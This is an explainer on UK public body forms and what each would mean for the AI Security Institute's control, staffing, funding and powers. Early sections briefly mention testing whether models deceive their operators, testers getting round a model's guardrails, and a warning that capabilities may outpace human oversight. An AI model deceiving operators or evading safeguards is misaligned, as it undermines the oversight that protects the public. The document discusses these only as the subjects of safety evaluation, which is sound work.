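# UK public body classifications and what they would mean for the AI Security Institute

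## What the AI Security Institute is and what its legal form decides

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is an organisation inside the UK government that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and studies how to make them safer. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. No Act of Parliament created it, and it has no legal powers of its own. People who want to change this often speak of putting it "on a statutory footing", a phrase that covers several different reforms. UK public organisations can take a number of established forms, and the form affects how far ministers control an organisation, who employs its staff, how it is funded and whether it can hold powers in its own name.

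### What the Institute does

The Institute's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation here is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, whether a determined user can get round its safeguards, or whether it can deceive the people operating it.

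When the Institute changed its name, Peter Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. By October 2026 the Institute had over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

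In the 2023 paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also wrote that the Institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information voluntarily. A developer can therefore refuse to submit a model, or submit it and release it whatever the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say this way of working is under threat because the Institute relies on the goodwill of the leading AI companies and cannot compel them.

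In practice the Institute has had early access to important models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 in which a minister said the Institute was one of only a handful of organisations to test Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, before their release. A peer replied that the Institute had found ways round the models' guardrails and that Anthropic had gone ahead with their launch anyway, and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister answered that regulators in each sector were best placed to deal with AI risks.

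The peer asked for more than access. A model-access power is a legal power to require a developer to give a public body access to a model for testing. It would not by itself allow anyone to stop a release, and Parliament could grant it without also granting a power to block one.

The Institute exerts much of its influence by giving advice. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers, and read from a letter the Institute had sent him. The passages he quoted include a warning that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that the Institute would publish details of new international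 standards. It also described the Prime Minister as "offering" companies the Institute's expertise for independent evaluation, which they remained free to decline.

### Where it sits in government

The AI Security Institute is a directorate, a team inside a ministerial department with no separate legal or administrative status. In October 2026 its website still described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the government had announced in July that it would divide that department's work among others. The government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, places the Institute in the Cabinet Office. Another announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, places it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new office that combines No. 10 and core Cabinet Office functions. Both are at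 the centre of government, under ministers.

Ministers were able to found, rename and move the Institute without an Act of Parliament because they have very broad powers over their own departments. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), the rulebook for central government spending, sets out the general position that ministers may do anything that legislation does not prohibit or limit. (The Treasury has since issued a 2026 version.) A later government could shrink or close the Institute in the same way. But this freedom covers only the running of government, so a minister who wants to force a private company to hand over a model needs legislation.

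### Three meanings of "statutory footing"

In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked the science secretary whether he planned to give the Institute statutory powers. Replying for the government in *AI Security Institute*, junior minister Feryal Clark (2025) made no commitment and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. The Institute is a directorate, which is not a legal person, so an Act would normally have to give the powers to someone else or turn the Institute into something that could hold them. "Statutory footing" can mean any of the following.

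**Powers for a minister.** Parliament can give a power to a minister, whose officials then use it in the minister's name. The Investment Security Unit works this way. Penketh notes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that the unit administers the National Security and Investment Act, under which ministers can examine and block business deals on security grounds. The unit is a team of officials, and in July 2026 the Prime Minister moved it from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

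**A body or office created by Act.** Parliament can also create an organisation or a single post by Act. One example in the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*, the main official guide to these forms, is the CIC Regulator, who oversees community interest companies (businesses that exist to benefit a community). Although the post comes from legislation and has its own remit, the handbook groups it with entities that departments administer internally and that do not operate at arm's length from ministers.

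Finally, ministers can give some work its own management, outside their daily control. The July 2026 reorganisation included a OneGov Delivery Agency to run services such as civil service recruitment, pensions and security vetting "at arm's length". The government announced it as an administrative change, and running these services through an agency gives nobody new powers over private companies.

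An Act could let a Secretary of State demand access to models while keeping the Institute's testers in their current directorate. This would deal with companies that refuse access. A different Act could establish an AI Security Institute with a board and a permanent remit, which would protect it from easy abolition but leave it as dependent on developers' cooperation as it is today. Ministers could also turn the Institute into a separately managed agency without an Act, which would give its managers more freedom in running it. A single bill could do all of this, but someone could support one change without wanting the others.

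### Four matters that depend on legal form

A body's legal form affects who can instruct it. Ministers can instruct the officials in a directorate. For a body further from ministerial control, a minister might set the broad strategy and leave operations to a board. The Cabinet Office's guiding principle is that the class of an arm's-length body should follow from the degree of freedom it needs from ministerial control. However, the Cabinet Office's separate guidance, *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s Length Bodies*, says that a need for independence does not in itself determine a body's form, and that independence comes from specifying how the body is to operate. For a testing body, the terms that matter would include who chooses the models to test and who decides whether to publish the results.

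The institute's legal form decides who employs its staff. Civil servants are employees of the Crown, which here means ministers and their departments, acting in the monarch's name. They have broadly comparable grades and salaries and can apply for posts across most of government. Staff of bodies outside the Crown are usually public servants, whose contracts are with the body itself. Under HM Treasury rules, even a body with a statutory power to set pay must use it in line with central pay controls, unless it has agreed other terms. Becoming a separate employer would therefore not by itself let the institute pay what it likes when competing with AI companies for staff.

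Each year a department asks Parliament for money in a formal request called an Estimate. A directorate spends part of its department's budget. Many separate bodies receive grant in aid, a regular payment from the department's Estimate that they can spend on a range of activities within agreed limits. A few bodies have their own Estimates.

Government spending needs a vote in Parliament, but the Treasury also requires room in the government's multi-year budgets, Treasury consent, sufficient legal powers, and assurance from an accounting officer that the spending is proper, feasible and good value. The accounting officer is the senior official who answers personally to Parliament for an organisation's use of public money, and in a department is its permanent head. If the accounting officer objects to a minister's plan and the two cannot agree, the minister can direct the officer to proceed.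 Separately managed bodies can also have accounting officers. The Treasury's published list includes the chief executive of the Met Office, the national weather service.

The Treasury delegates spending authority to a department up to certain limits, and the department agrees similar limits with its arm's-length bodies, normally no higher than its own. Novel or contentious spending needs the Treasury's consent whatever the amount.

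An organisation's legal form decides whether it exists in law. A body corporate has legal personality, which means the law treats it as a person separate from the people who run it. It can hold powers and property, make contracts, employ staff, and sue and be sued in its own name. An Act, a Royal Charter or registration under the Companies Act 2006 can create one. A directorate has no legal personality, so its contracts and legal disputes belong to the department or its minister.

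A separate body's sponsor department funds and oversees it and answers for it in Parliament. The framework document is the agreement between them on roles, delegated authority and reporting. Even a body with its own Act usually has both, so the Act is only part of what governs its daily work.

### The five forms

The Institute could keep its present form or take one of four others.

- A **directorate** is a team inside a ministerial department, under the same ministers and the same permanent head as its colleagues.
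- An **executive agency** is a separately managed unit that legally remains part of its department, such as the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency.
- A **non-departmental public body** (NDPB) has a role in national government but is neither a department nor part of one; executive NDPBs, such as the Environment Agency, carry out functions, and advisory ones only advise.
- A **non-ministerial department** is a government department in its own right that a board or office-holder runs in place of a minister, such as the Food Standards Agency.
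- A **public corporation** is a publicly controlled body that covers enough of its costs by sales for statisticians to place it outside central government, such as the mapping agency Ordnance Survey.

The table shows where each form usually stands on the four matters, based on the Cabinet Office's handbook. The NDPB row describes executive NDPBs, and all five forms have exceptions.

| Form | Who directs it | Staff | Money | Own legal personality |
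|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | Ministers, through the department | Civil servants | Part of the department's Estimate | No |
| Executive agency | A chief executive, within policy that the department sets | Civil servants | Part of the department's Estimate | No |
| NDPB | A board, within a strategy that the department usually sets | Public servants | Usually grant in aid, sometimes levies | Yes |
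| Non-ministerial department | A board or office-holder, sometimes within a department's strategy | Civil servants | Usually its own Estimate | Usually |
| Public corporation | Its own management, day to day | Varies | Mainly sales or fees | Varies |

Only three of the five are classes that the Cabinet Office assigns: executive agencies, NDPBs and non-ministerial departments. The government's guidance page *Public bodies* uses the term "arm's-length body" for all three. A directorate needs no class, because it is part of a department. "Public corporation" belongs to a separate system, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs for the national accounts. The ONS classifies a body as a public corporation, whatever its founders call it, if government controls it, it has substantial day-to-day independence, and it earns more than half of its production costs by selling goods or services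 at prices that influence demand.

The two systems can therefore overlap. The ONS has counted some executive agencies as public corporations because they funded themselves through sales, while the Cabinet Office continued to treat them as parts of departments with civil service staff. A new classification also does not always change how a body works. The Institute for Government's *Public bodies*, an explainer from a London think tank, gives the example of Defence Equipment and Support, which manages military procurement. The body described itself as an executive agency in its accounts as early as 2015, but the Cabinet Office classified it as one only in 2020, apparently with no major change in its finances, governance or work.

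## Directorates, where officials use a minister's powers

Acts of Parliament usually give executive powers to "the Secretary of State", the title held by most heads of government departments. Officials make most decisions under these powers, often without the minister seeing the papers. The courts allow this under the Carltona principle, which treats an official's decision on a minister's behalf as the minister's own. If Parliament gave the Secretary of State a power to access AI models, staff of a directorate such as the AI Security Institute could normally use it, although the directorate itself cannot hold powers.

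### Carltona v Commissioners of Works

The principle takes its name from Carltona Ltd's wartime dispute over the requisition of a factory, described in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). The Defence (General) Regulations 1939 allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property. The First Commissioner was the Minister of Works and Planning, but an assistant secretary in that ministry, a civil servant, decided to requisition the factory. Carltona argued that a commissioner should have made that decision personally.

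The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1943. Lord Greene, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, and ministries had made thousands of requisitions, so the regulations could not have required a minister to consider every case. His constitutional reason was that officials act under the minister's authority and the minister answers to Parliament for the result. If a minister gave important work to someone too junior, Lord Greene thought the place to complain was Parliament, where the minister would have to answer for that choice too.

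The Supreme Court explained the principle further in 2015 in the Bourgass case (listed on The National Archives website as *R v Secretary of State for Justice*). A departmental official's act is the minister's act, so strictly speaking the minister does not delegate anything. A delegate uses a power in his or her own name.

### Limits on the principle

Parliament can require a minister to act in person. For example, the Immigration Act 1971 rules out decisions by "a person acting under his authority" for a few powers. Courts can also infer this requirement when an Act does not state it. Even when a minister can act through an official, the minister's choice of official must be rational and fair.

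The seriousness of a decision does not by itself prevent officials from making it for a minister. In the Golden Chemicals case of 1976, an official called the Inspector of Companies had used the Secretary of State's power to ask a court to wind up a company. The judge accepted that using this power could badly damage a company's reputation or finances, but held that the minister did not have to use it personally.

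R v Adams reached the opposite result. In July 1973 a Minister of State, a rank below Secretary of State, signed an interim custody order to detain Gerry Adams, later president of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. Adams twice tried to escape, and courts convicted him both times. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered such a case personally. In his appeal, both sides assumed that the Secretary of State had not done so.

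The Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions, mainly because of the wording of the 1972 Order that governed detention. One paragraph allowed the Secretary of State to make a custody order where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. A separate paragraph allowed junior ministers to sign an order "of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr, giving the judgment, concluded that the Order must have separated making from signing deliberately. He also relied on the seriousness of detaining people without trial, possibly without limit, and on the workload being manageable. A later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, had considered every order himself from March 1974.

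Lord Kerr also doubted, provisionally, whether courts should presume that the Carltona principle applies unless an Act excludes it. He preferred to look at the Act's framework and language and the importance of the subject. *The Gerry Adams judgment*, by barristers at Landmark Chambers, suggested that officials who had assumed a general authority to act for ministers might need to reconsider.

A model-access power could raise this problem. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a minister could probably consider every demand personally, and a demand could have serious commercial consequences. But nobody would lose their liberty, and Golden Chemicals suggests that officials can use a power that threatens a company's survival. A bill could avoid the argument by stating which decisions officials may take and which, if any, the minister must take personally.

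### What Parliament and the courts have done since Adams

Parliament responded in 2023 with sections 46 and 47 of the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act, which declared the old custody orders valid and blocked legal claims based on their supposed invalidity. Ekins and Laws, who had campaigned for Parliament to reverse the effects of the judgment, trace what followed in *Legislating about Gerry Adams and Carltona* (2025). In February 2024 the Northern Ireland High Court declared the sections incompatible with human rights law because they interfered retrospectively with ongoing legal proceedings without adequate justification. Such a declaration does not strike down an Act. The Labour government elected that July dropped its predecessor's appeal, and in December it tabled a draft order to repeal the sections.

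The government tried again in a new bill. Two of its clauses would treat any custody order made by a junior minister as an order of the Secretary of State, with retrospective effect, according to the ministerial statement *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025). The Commons passed the bill by 330 votes to 178 in October 2026, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict*. The Lords debated it at second reading on 2 December, according to *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (4ni, 2026).

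The two clauses only concern interim custody orders. Ekins and Laws had proposed a wider rule, covering any legislation that gives a function to a minister and allows someone else to sign the document. The clauses would leave Lord Kerr's approach in place for other Acts, including a future one on AI.

### Who answers in court and who gives instructions

A directorate's decisions are legally the minister's, so a company that wants to challenge one sues the minister, usually through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully. When the owners of the broadband company Upp challenged an order under the National Security and Investment Act to sell it, the defendant was a minister, not the Investment Security Unit, whose officials administer the Act. The title of the Court of Appeal's *L1T FM Holdings Limited -v- Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025)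 also records that the Chancellor, a Cabinet Office minister, replaced the Business Secretary as defendant.

Officials may be named in these cases. In 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected the government's practice of routinely blacking out junior civil servants' names in documents disclosed for judicial review, as Doughty Street Chambers explain in *Anonymity of junior civil servants in judicial review proceedings*.

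The minister can also take a decision personally, overrule an official, or tell the official in advance what to decide. In Bourgass, the Supreme Court treated it as obvious that departmental officials must carry out their minister's instructions and supply the information the minister wants. A minister could therefore choose which models a testing directorate examined, put one company ahead of another, or keep a report private, unless an Act forbade it.

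The minister must still stay within the law. For example, a minister could not lawfully use a statutory power to test models for security risks as a way to punish a company for criticising the government. *AGO Legal Risk Guidance* (2026), written for government lawyers by the Attorney General's Office, says the Ministerial Code places an "overarching duty" on ministers to comply with the law. But judicial review is a weak protection for scientific independence, because a lawful decision can still be a poor choice of what to test.

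### Giving powers to a named official

An Act could give the power to make a decision to the holder of a specific post, such as a chief evaluator, rather than to the Secretary of State. The Carltona principle would not apply to that decision. The court said in Bourgass that the holder of a statutory office exercises powers personally and is responsible for how they use them. A minister could direct the office-holder only where the law allowed it.

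Prison governors are a long-standing example. The Prison Act 1952 and the rules made under it give governors certain powers directly, including power over prison discipline. In Leech (1988), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary could not tell a governor how to decide a disciplinary charge. Lord Bridge said that if a Home Office official tried to do so at a hearing, "the governor would properly send him packing". At the time, the prison service was still part of the Home Office and had not yet become an executive agency. A statutory office can therefore have independence inside a ministerial department, at least for particular decisions.

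Bourgass shows a drawback of this arrangement. Prison rules required the Secretary of State's authority to keep a prisoner in segregation for more than 72 hours, and managers inside prisons had been giving that authority. The court held that they could not, because the law had set governors and their staff apart from the minister's departmental officials, who can normally use the minister's powers. In the earlier case of Oladehinde, however, immigration officers with statutory duties of their own could also use the Home Secretary's powers. A bill that divided powers between a chief evaluator and a minister would need to specify whether the evaluator could also use the minister's powers.

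Accident investigators are a closer comparison with AI testers. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, and the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003 directly gives its inspectors powers to enter railway property, demand records and require people to answer questions. The Secretary of State appoints the inspectors without needing a separate corporation to employ them. Parliament could give AI testers access powers in much the same way and require them to publish their findings.

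A clause in the Act that reserves decisions to an official would protect individual decisions and test results from interference by ministers, but it would do little to stop them running the organisation down, because the department would still control its staff and money. A chief evaluator might be free to examine any model and then find that the department had moved half the testing team to other work. The Act could make the post more secure by setting a fixed term and limiting the grounds for dismissal. It could even require the Secretary of State to provide adequate resources, although people would probably disagree about what was adequate.

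### The rules for staff

Staff in a directorate are civil servants. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. A department must normally advertise a post, assess candidates against the same criteria and offer the job to the best one. Neither a minister nor a testing team's director can simply appoint the people they want.

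The Act makes exceptions for special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, and for some senior diplomatic posts. It also allows the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of recruitment, to permit others. Under the Commission's recruitment principles, departments can make temporary appointments without a competition, normally for up to two years, take people on secondment from other organisations, and bring back former civil servants. These exceptions help a directorate that needs a specialist quickly, but a researcher appointed temporarily will usually have to win a competition to stay permanently.

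Nationality is a harder barrier for some AI researchers. The general rule is that the civil service can employ:

- UK and Irish citizens;
- citizens of Commonwealth countries, such as India, Canada, Australia and Nigeria, who have the right to work in the UK;
- citizens of EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland who have settled or pre-settled status, which is mainly for people who lived in the UK before 2021, and some of their family members;
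- certain Turkish citizens with rights under older agreements.

A work visa does not make anyone else eligible. The rules therefore normally exclude researchers whose only citizenship is American, Chinese, Israeli, Japanese or South Korean, along with most French and German citizens who arrived after 2020. Someone with both American and British citizenship can apply. The most sensitive posts are open only to UK nationals. Security vetting can also rule people out, because applicants are usually expected to have lived in the UK for several years.

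Under the Aliens' Employment Act 1955, a minister can make an exception to the general rule by certifying that a department may employ a foreign national, either because that person has exceptional qualifications or experience or because no suitably qualified eligible person is readily available. Certificates last for up to five years. They could work for a few leading researchers, but would be a cumbersome way to recruit a whole team internationally.

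The Civil Service Code requires civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. They must present facts truthfully, base advice on evidence and serve governments of any party equally well. A minister could not properly order a tester to falsify a result or hide inconvenient evidence from ministers. A tester who received such an order could complain within the department and then to the Civil Service Commission.

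Under the Code, a tester could insist on an accurate report but must not release it, or any other official information, without authority. Once ministers have made a decision, officials must not frustrate it by refusing to carry it out.

### How a directorate gets its money

The Treasury agrees a multi-year settlement with each department. Ministers and senior officials then divide each year's money among the department's teams and programmes. Parliament votes on the department's Estimate, which sets separate limits for broad categories such as day-to-day spending and investment. The Estimate breaks each limit down into lines for groups of activities, and a small directorate often shares a line with other teams.

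This makes a directorate's money easy to move during the financial year, which runs from April to March. A department can usually shift funds between lines within the same parliamentary limit without another vote, as long as it follows Treasury rules. Some changes need the Treasury's agreement, such as taking money from a ring-fenced programme or using investment funds for running costs. To change the limits themselves, the department asks Parliament in a Supplementary Estimate, normally early in the calendar year.

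A minister could use this flexibility to find money for more AI testing within weeks, and the next minister could remove it just as quickly. Even if a budget has been announced for several years, the directorate has no legal right to it. Computing power is an obvious target for savings because a large purchase can often wait until the following year. MPs may see little of these changes in an Estimate if the directorate has no line of its own.

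### Moving a directorate or a power between departments

The Prime Minister decides how to divide work between departments and can move a team without a vote in Parliament. In June 2025, Starmer's written statement *Machinery of Government* moved responsibility for government cyber-security from the Cabinet Office to the science department "immediately". Staff keep the same employer, because civil servants in both departments work for the Crown. The departments and the Treasury agree the budget transfer, and the next Supplementary Estimate adjusts the amounts Parliament has approved.

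Even a carefully planned department may not last. The Institute for Government called the 2023 creation of the science department a rare example of a carefully planned reorganisation, but in July 2026 the government announced that it would break the department up. Reorganisations can also take longer than their announcements suggest. MPs were still asking where some of the department's teams would go two weeks after the announcement, according to *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

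If the Prime Minister moves a team from one Secretary of State's department to another's, a power that an Act gives to "the Secretary of State" can go with it without a change to the Act. In law there is a single office of Secretary of State, which several people hold at once, so any of them can use the power. Other ministers do not share that office, so the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, for example, would need a transfer of the power unless he or she was also a Secretary of State.

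The Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 allows the monarch, on ministers' advice, to make an Order in Council that transfers functions from one minister to another or lets two ministers share them. The order can also transfer property, contracts and legal proceedings, and change the minister's title in existing Acts. Either House of Parliament can normally annul such an order but cannot amend it, and annulments are extremely rare.

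The AI Security Institute has no statutory functions, so none had to be moved by an order of this kind when it transferred to the centre of government in July 2026. A model-access power would make a later move slightly more complicated, depending on which minister held it. If the Act gave the power to a named official, the Prime Minister could not hand it to a minister using the 1975 Act, which covers only ministers' functions. The Prime Minister could still put the official's team under a different department.

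## Public corporations, which live mainly on sales

British governments first used public corporations widely for electricity, transport and coal, which they wanted to own without having ministers run them day to day. The term now mainly describes a category in the national accounts for publicly controlled bodies that fund themselves mainly through sales. Their legal forms vary widely. An AI testing body could qualify if it sold enough tests, but probably wouldn't if the law forced companies to buy them.

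### From nationalised industries to trading funds

In 1926 an Act of Parliament created the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid. The board sold electricity in bulk to local suppliers, and was neither a government department nor a private company. The London Passenger Transport Board, which ran the capital's buses, trams and Underground, followed in 1933. Herbert Morrison, the Labour politician who had introduced the original bill for the London board, argued that appointed experts should manage such businesses commercially in the public interest.

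The Labour government elected in 1945 used this model for coal, railways, electricity and gas. Under the Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946, the minister appointed the National Coal Board and could give it general directions in the national interest. Under the Act, the board was expected to cover its costs on average across good and bad years. Ministers also pressed the nationalised industries informally about prices, investment and closures. Governments sold most of these industries in the 1980s and 1990s.

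The Government Trading Funds Act 1973 allowed parts of departments to finance themselves from their own receipts. Most of these "trading funds" were executive agencies that statisticians counted as public corporations. The Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies*, the first part of its handbook, barred executive agencies from becoming trading funds because being both an executive agency and a public corporation brought conflicting controls.

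### Statutory corporations and public corporations

A statutory corporation is a legal person that an Act of Parliament creates. Many non-departmental public bodies (NDPBs) have this legal form, including the Environment Agency. "Public corporation" is a statistical term, and ONS (2025) explains that an organisation's legal form does not affect whether it is one. Decisions by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) include these:

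| Organisation | Legal form | Statistical sector |
|---|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory | Government-owned company | Public corporation |
| National Wealth Fund | Government-owned company | Central government |
| Crown Commercial Service | Executive agency | Public corporation |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Executive agency | Central government |
| BBC | Corporation under a Royal Charter | Mostly central government |

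The Crown Commercial Service, which helped public bodies buy goods and services, earned most of its money from a levy on customers who could have used other suppliers. The National Wealth Fund invests in large projects. In November 2026, ONS placed it in central government, partly because ministers constrain its investments and funding, and because it does not operate like a normal commercial lender.

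Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a statutory corporation under the Office of Communications Act 2002. This gives it legal personality but does not make it a public corporation in the national accounts. Ofcom also charges the companies it regulates, but that alone does not make it a public corporation either, because the ONS would need to decide whether those charges were sales.

### How the ONS decides

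The ONS first asks whether the organisation is an "institutional unit", meaning it makes its own decisions about its main work. According to ONS guidance on the public sector, such a unit can own assets, take on debts, enter into contracts, be held legally responsible for its economic decisions and produce a full set of accounts. If an organisation cannot do these things, the ONS treats it as part of the body that controls it.

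Legal personality is not enough to pass. The Historical Institutional Abuse Redress Board, which handles compensation claims in Northern Ireland, is a body corporate. The ONS still treated it as part of a Northern Ireland department because departments owned its assets and it could not produce its own accounts. A testing body could have a similar problem if a minister had to approve every test.

The ONS then asks whether the public sector controls the organisation. Control means the ability to decide its general policy, even if nobody uses that ability. The right to appoint or remove most of the board is enough. For example, the Independent Monitoring Authority, which checks whether UK public bodies respect the rights of European citizens after Brexit, is independent of government in the everyday sense. But the ONS counts it as publicly controlled because the Justice Secretary appoints its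 board members and can end a non-executive member's appointment early.

Finally, the ONS applies a "market test" to check whether the organisation sells at "economically significant prices", meaning prices that substantially influence how much customers buy and how much the seller supplies. The ONS looks for competitors, customers with a real choice, and signs that the organisation adjusts its output as a business would. An organisation that only provides support services to the rest of government fails the test.

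The Atomic Weapons Establishment failed the test because it supplied only the government, which had chosen it without competition. Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker that the Ministry of Defence bought in 2021, also supplies some defence components without competing for the contracts. It passed because the ONS judged its prices economically significant, as private companies' prices are in markets with few suppliers.

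An organisation must also cover more than half its production costs from sales, usually over at least three years, but it does not need to make a profit. Lump-sum government grants and taxes do not count as sales. Production costs include wages, purchases, depreciation, some taxes and net interest.

A new organisation has no accounts to test, so the ONS can use its business plan and review the decision after a few years. It did this for TfW Fibre, a Welsh broadband network company, which had interested customers and faced competition before it was fully operational. A new AI testing body would need similar evidence that companies intended to buy its services.

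### A testing body with £100 million in costs

Suppose a testing body has production costs of £100 million a year, and a government grant covers whatever its fees do not. (These figures are only illustrative.)

If the AI Security Institute collects £20 million in fees, sales cover at most 20% of its costs, so it belongs to central government whatever the fees are for.

If the body collects £60 million in fees and they all count as sales, sales would cover 60% of its costs, which could make it a public corporation. But suppose developers choose to spend £25 million on its tests when they could have used a competitor, and pay the other £35 million because the law requires it. Only the £25 million is likely to count as sales. That would cover 25% of the body's costs, so it would stay in central government.

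Government payments for specific tests could also count as sales if the body won the work in an open tender, but a grant towards its general running costs would not.

Only part of the price of computers counts as a production cost in the year they are bought. Suppose a new body spends £60 million on running costs in its first year and £40 million on computers that will last four years. Its production costs that year are about £70 million, made up of the running costs and £10 million of depreciation, so it would need sales of just over £35 million to pass.

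### Why compulsory fees may not count

A charge is a tax in the national accounts if it is compulsory and the payer receives nothing of matching value in return. ONS (2019) treats a charge as compulsory if anyone who chooses to do an activity has to pay it. Nobody has to release an AI model, but if every company that released one had to pay the testing body, the charge would be compulsory.

The payment could still be a fee if the testers did substantial work for the company and charged roughly what the work cost. A driving test fee works this way. However, the ONS separates market from non-market fees and counts only market fees as sales. If a company has to buy a test from a single public body, the price has little effect on whether it buys one.

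The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is the closest comparison. It charges pharmaceutical companies the full cost of services such as inspections and licensing, but they cannot go to another regulator. ONS therefore decided that the agency's fees were not economically significant and placed it in central government. The Cabinet Office's older guidance says that charges for regulatory work such as quality testing can help a body qualify as a public corporation if they significantly benefit the payer. ONS's decision suggests that this benefit would not be enough if the testing body had a legal monopoly.

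Some charges would look even more like taxes. HM Land Registry's registration charge depends on a property's value, not the work involved, so the ONS treats it as out of proportion to the service. A charge based on an AI developer's turnover could be out of proportion too. The ONS also counts the levies that fund the Financial Services Compensation Scheme as taxes, because they mainly benefit customers and the industry as a whole. A levy for general AI safety research would probably be a tax for the same reason.

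| Charge | Probable classification | Counts as sales? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer chooses to buy a test that competitors also offer | Market fee | Yes |
| A developer must buy a test from one public body, at cost | Non-market fee | No |
| Large developers must pay a share of turnover towards safety research | Tax | No |

If a developer paid a single fee for both a test to help it comply with safety rules and surprise inspections, the ONS might treat the whole fee as a tax. HM Treasury's *Class (2013) 2* (2013), which follows an earlier version of the international rules, distinguishes monitoring from enforcement. It compares monitoring to a speedometer, which helps a driver stay within the law, and enforcement to a radar speed trap.

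Whether a charge counts as a fee or a tax matters even for a body in central government. Departments can generally use fee income to increase their spending, but tax revenue normally either goes to the Exchequer or is matched by a cut in the department's funding from the Treasury. A bill that established a levy would therefore not by itself guarantee that the testing body received the money.

### What changes for ministers and staff

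The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the UK's measurement standards and does research for government and industry. It is a company, and the science secretary owned all of it when it agreed its current framework document with the science department (NPL, 2025). According to the document, both the Treasury's classification team and the ONS class NPL as a public corporation.

NPL's board makes day-to-day decisions. The Secretary of State appoints the chair, approves the choice of chief executive and approves the corporate plan every year. The company also needs approval to change its approach to pay or to make acquisitions worth more than 15% of its net assets. Ministers can therefore heavily influence its direction without managing individual experiments.

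Under the framework document, one team in the department acts for NPL's owner and a separate team buys measurement work from the laboratory. The two must coordinate so that they do not give NPL conflicting instructions. An AI testing company would benefit from the same separation, because officials who wanted a particular test done quickly might otherwise use their influence over its leadership or budget to get it.

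NPL employs its own staff, so the civil service nationality rules do not apply to them. The rules would not apply to an AI testing company's staff either. Such a company could also have more freedom over pay, but only as far as its owner allowed.

Ordnance Survey has been a public corporation under two legal forms. It was a trading fund from 1999 to 2015, legally part of government and staffed by civil servants. In 2015 it became a government-owned company with its own legal personality and employees. Government still buys much of its mapping data for public bodies to use. The change of legal form affected its staff and contracts more than its statistical classification did.

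A company or statutory corporation has legal personality, so Parliament could give it a model-access power directly. A trading fund inside a department could not hold that power itself, although its officials might be able to use one held by a minister.

### Budgets and borrowing

Under HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* for 2025–26, spending by bodies that the ONS places in central government generally counts against their department's budget. For a public corporation, the department mainly budgets for the money that passes between it and the corporation, such as subsidies, loans and dividends. A testing corporation could therefore expand as its sales grew without taking an equal amount from the department's other programmes.

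Central government bodies also face pay controls and the requirements of *Managing Public Money*, according to OSR, the regulator of official statistics. A new classification can have substantial effects. Chowen reported in *Colleges return to public sector, ONS announces* that England's further education colleges faced new controls on borrowing and senior pay when the ONS moved them into the public sector in 2022.

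Public corporations have more commercial freedom, but their founding law or agreement with government usually restricts their borrowing. Their debts also count towards public sector net debt. A lender might want to know whether the government would rescue a corporation that lost its customers.

### Relying on the companies it tests

If a testing body charged fees, the companies that create the need for testing would pay for it, instead of taxpayers. The body could also hire more people as demand grew, without waiting for the next spending review, and would be less exposed to ministers seeking savings.

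But the testing body would have only a few large customers. If five of them each paid £12 million to a body with costs of £100 million, losing one would cost it 12% of its budget. Managers would know this when they decided how rigorously to test a model or whether to publish a result that would embarrass a customer. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and could shop around for a better rating.

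The market test makes this worse, because fees are most likely to count as sales when customers can refuse to buy or choose a competitor, which is also when they have the most influence over the tester. A compulsory fee would reduce that influence, but would probably put the tester in central government, where it would have less commercial freedom. Losing that freedom seems worthwhile for a body whose main job is to find dangers that developers might prefer not to publicise.

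Fees could also skew the work towards tests that developers want. A company might pay to check whether its safeguards stop criminals, but it has less reason to fund research into risks from the whole industry's models. NPL deals with this partly by selling measurement programmes to the government as well as services to companies. Some of its publicly supported schemes give UK companies up to 20 days of free specialist help, according to NPL (2026).

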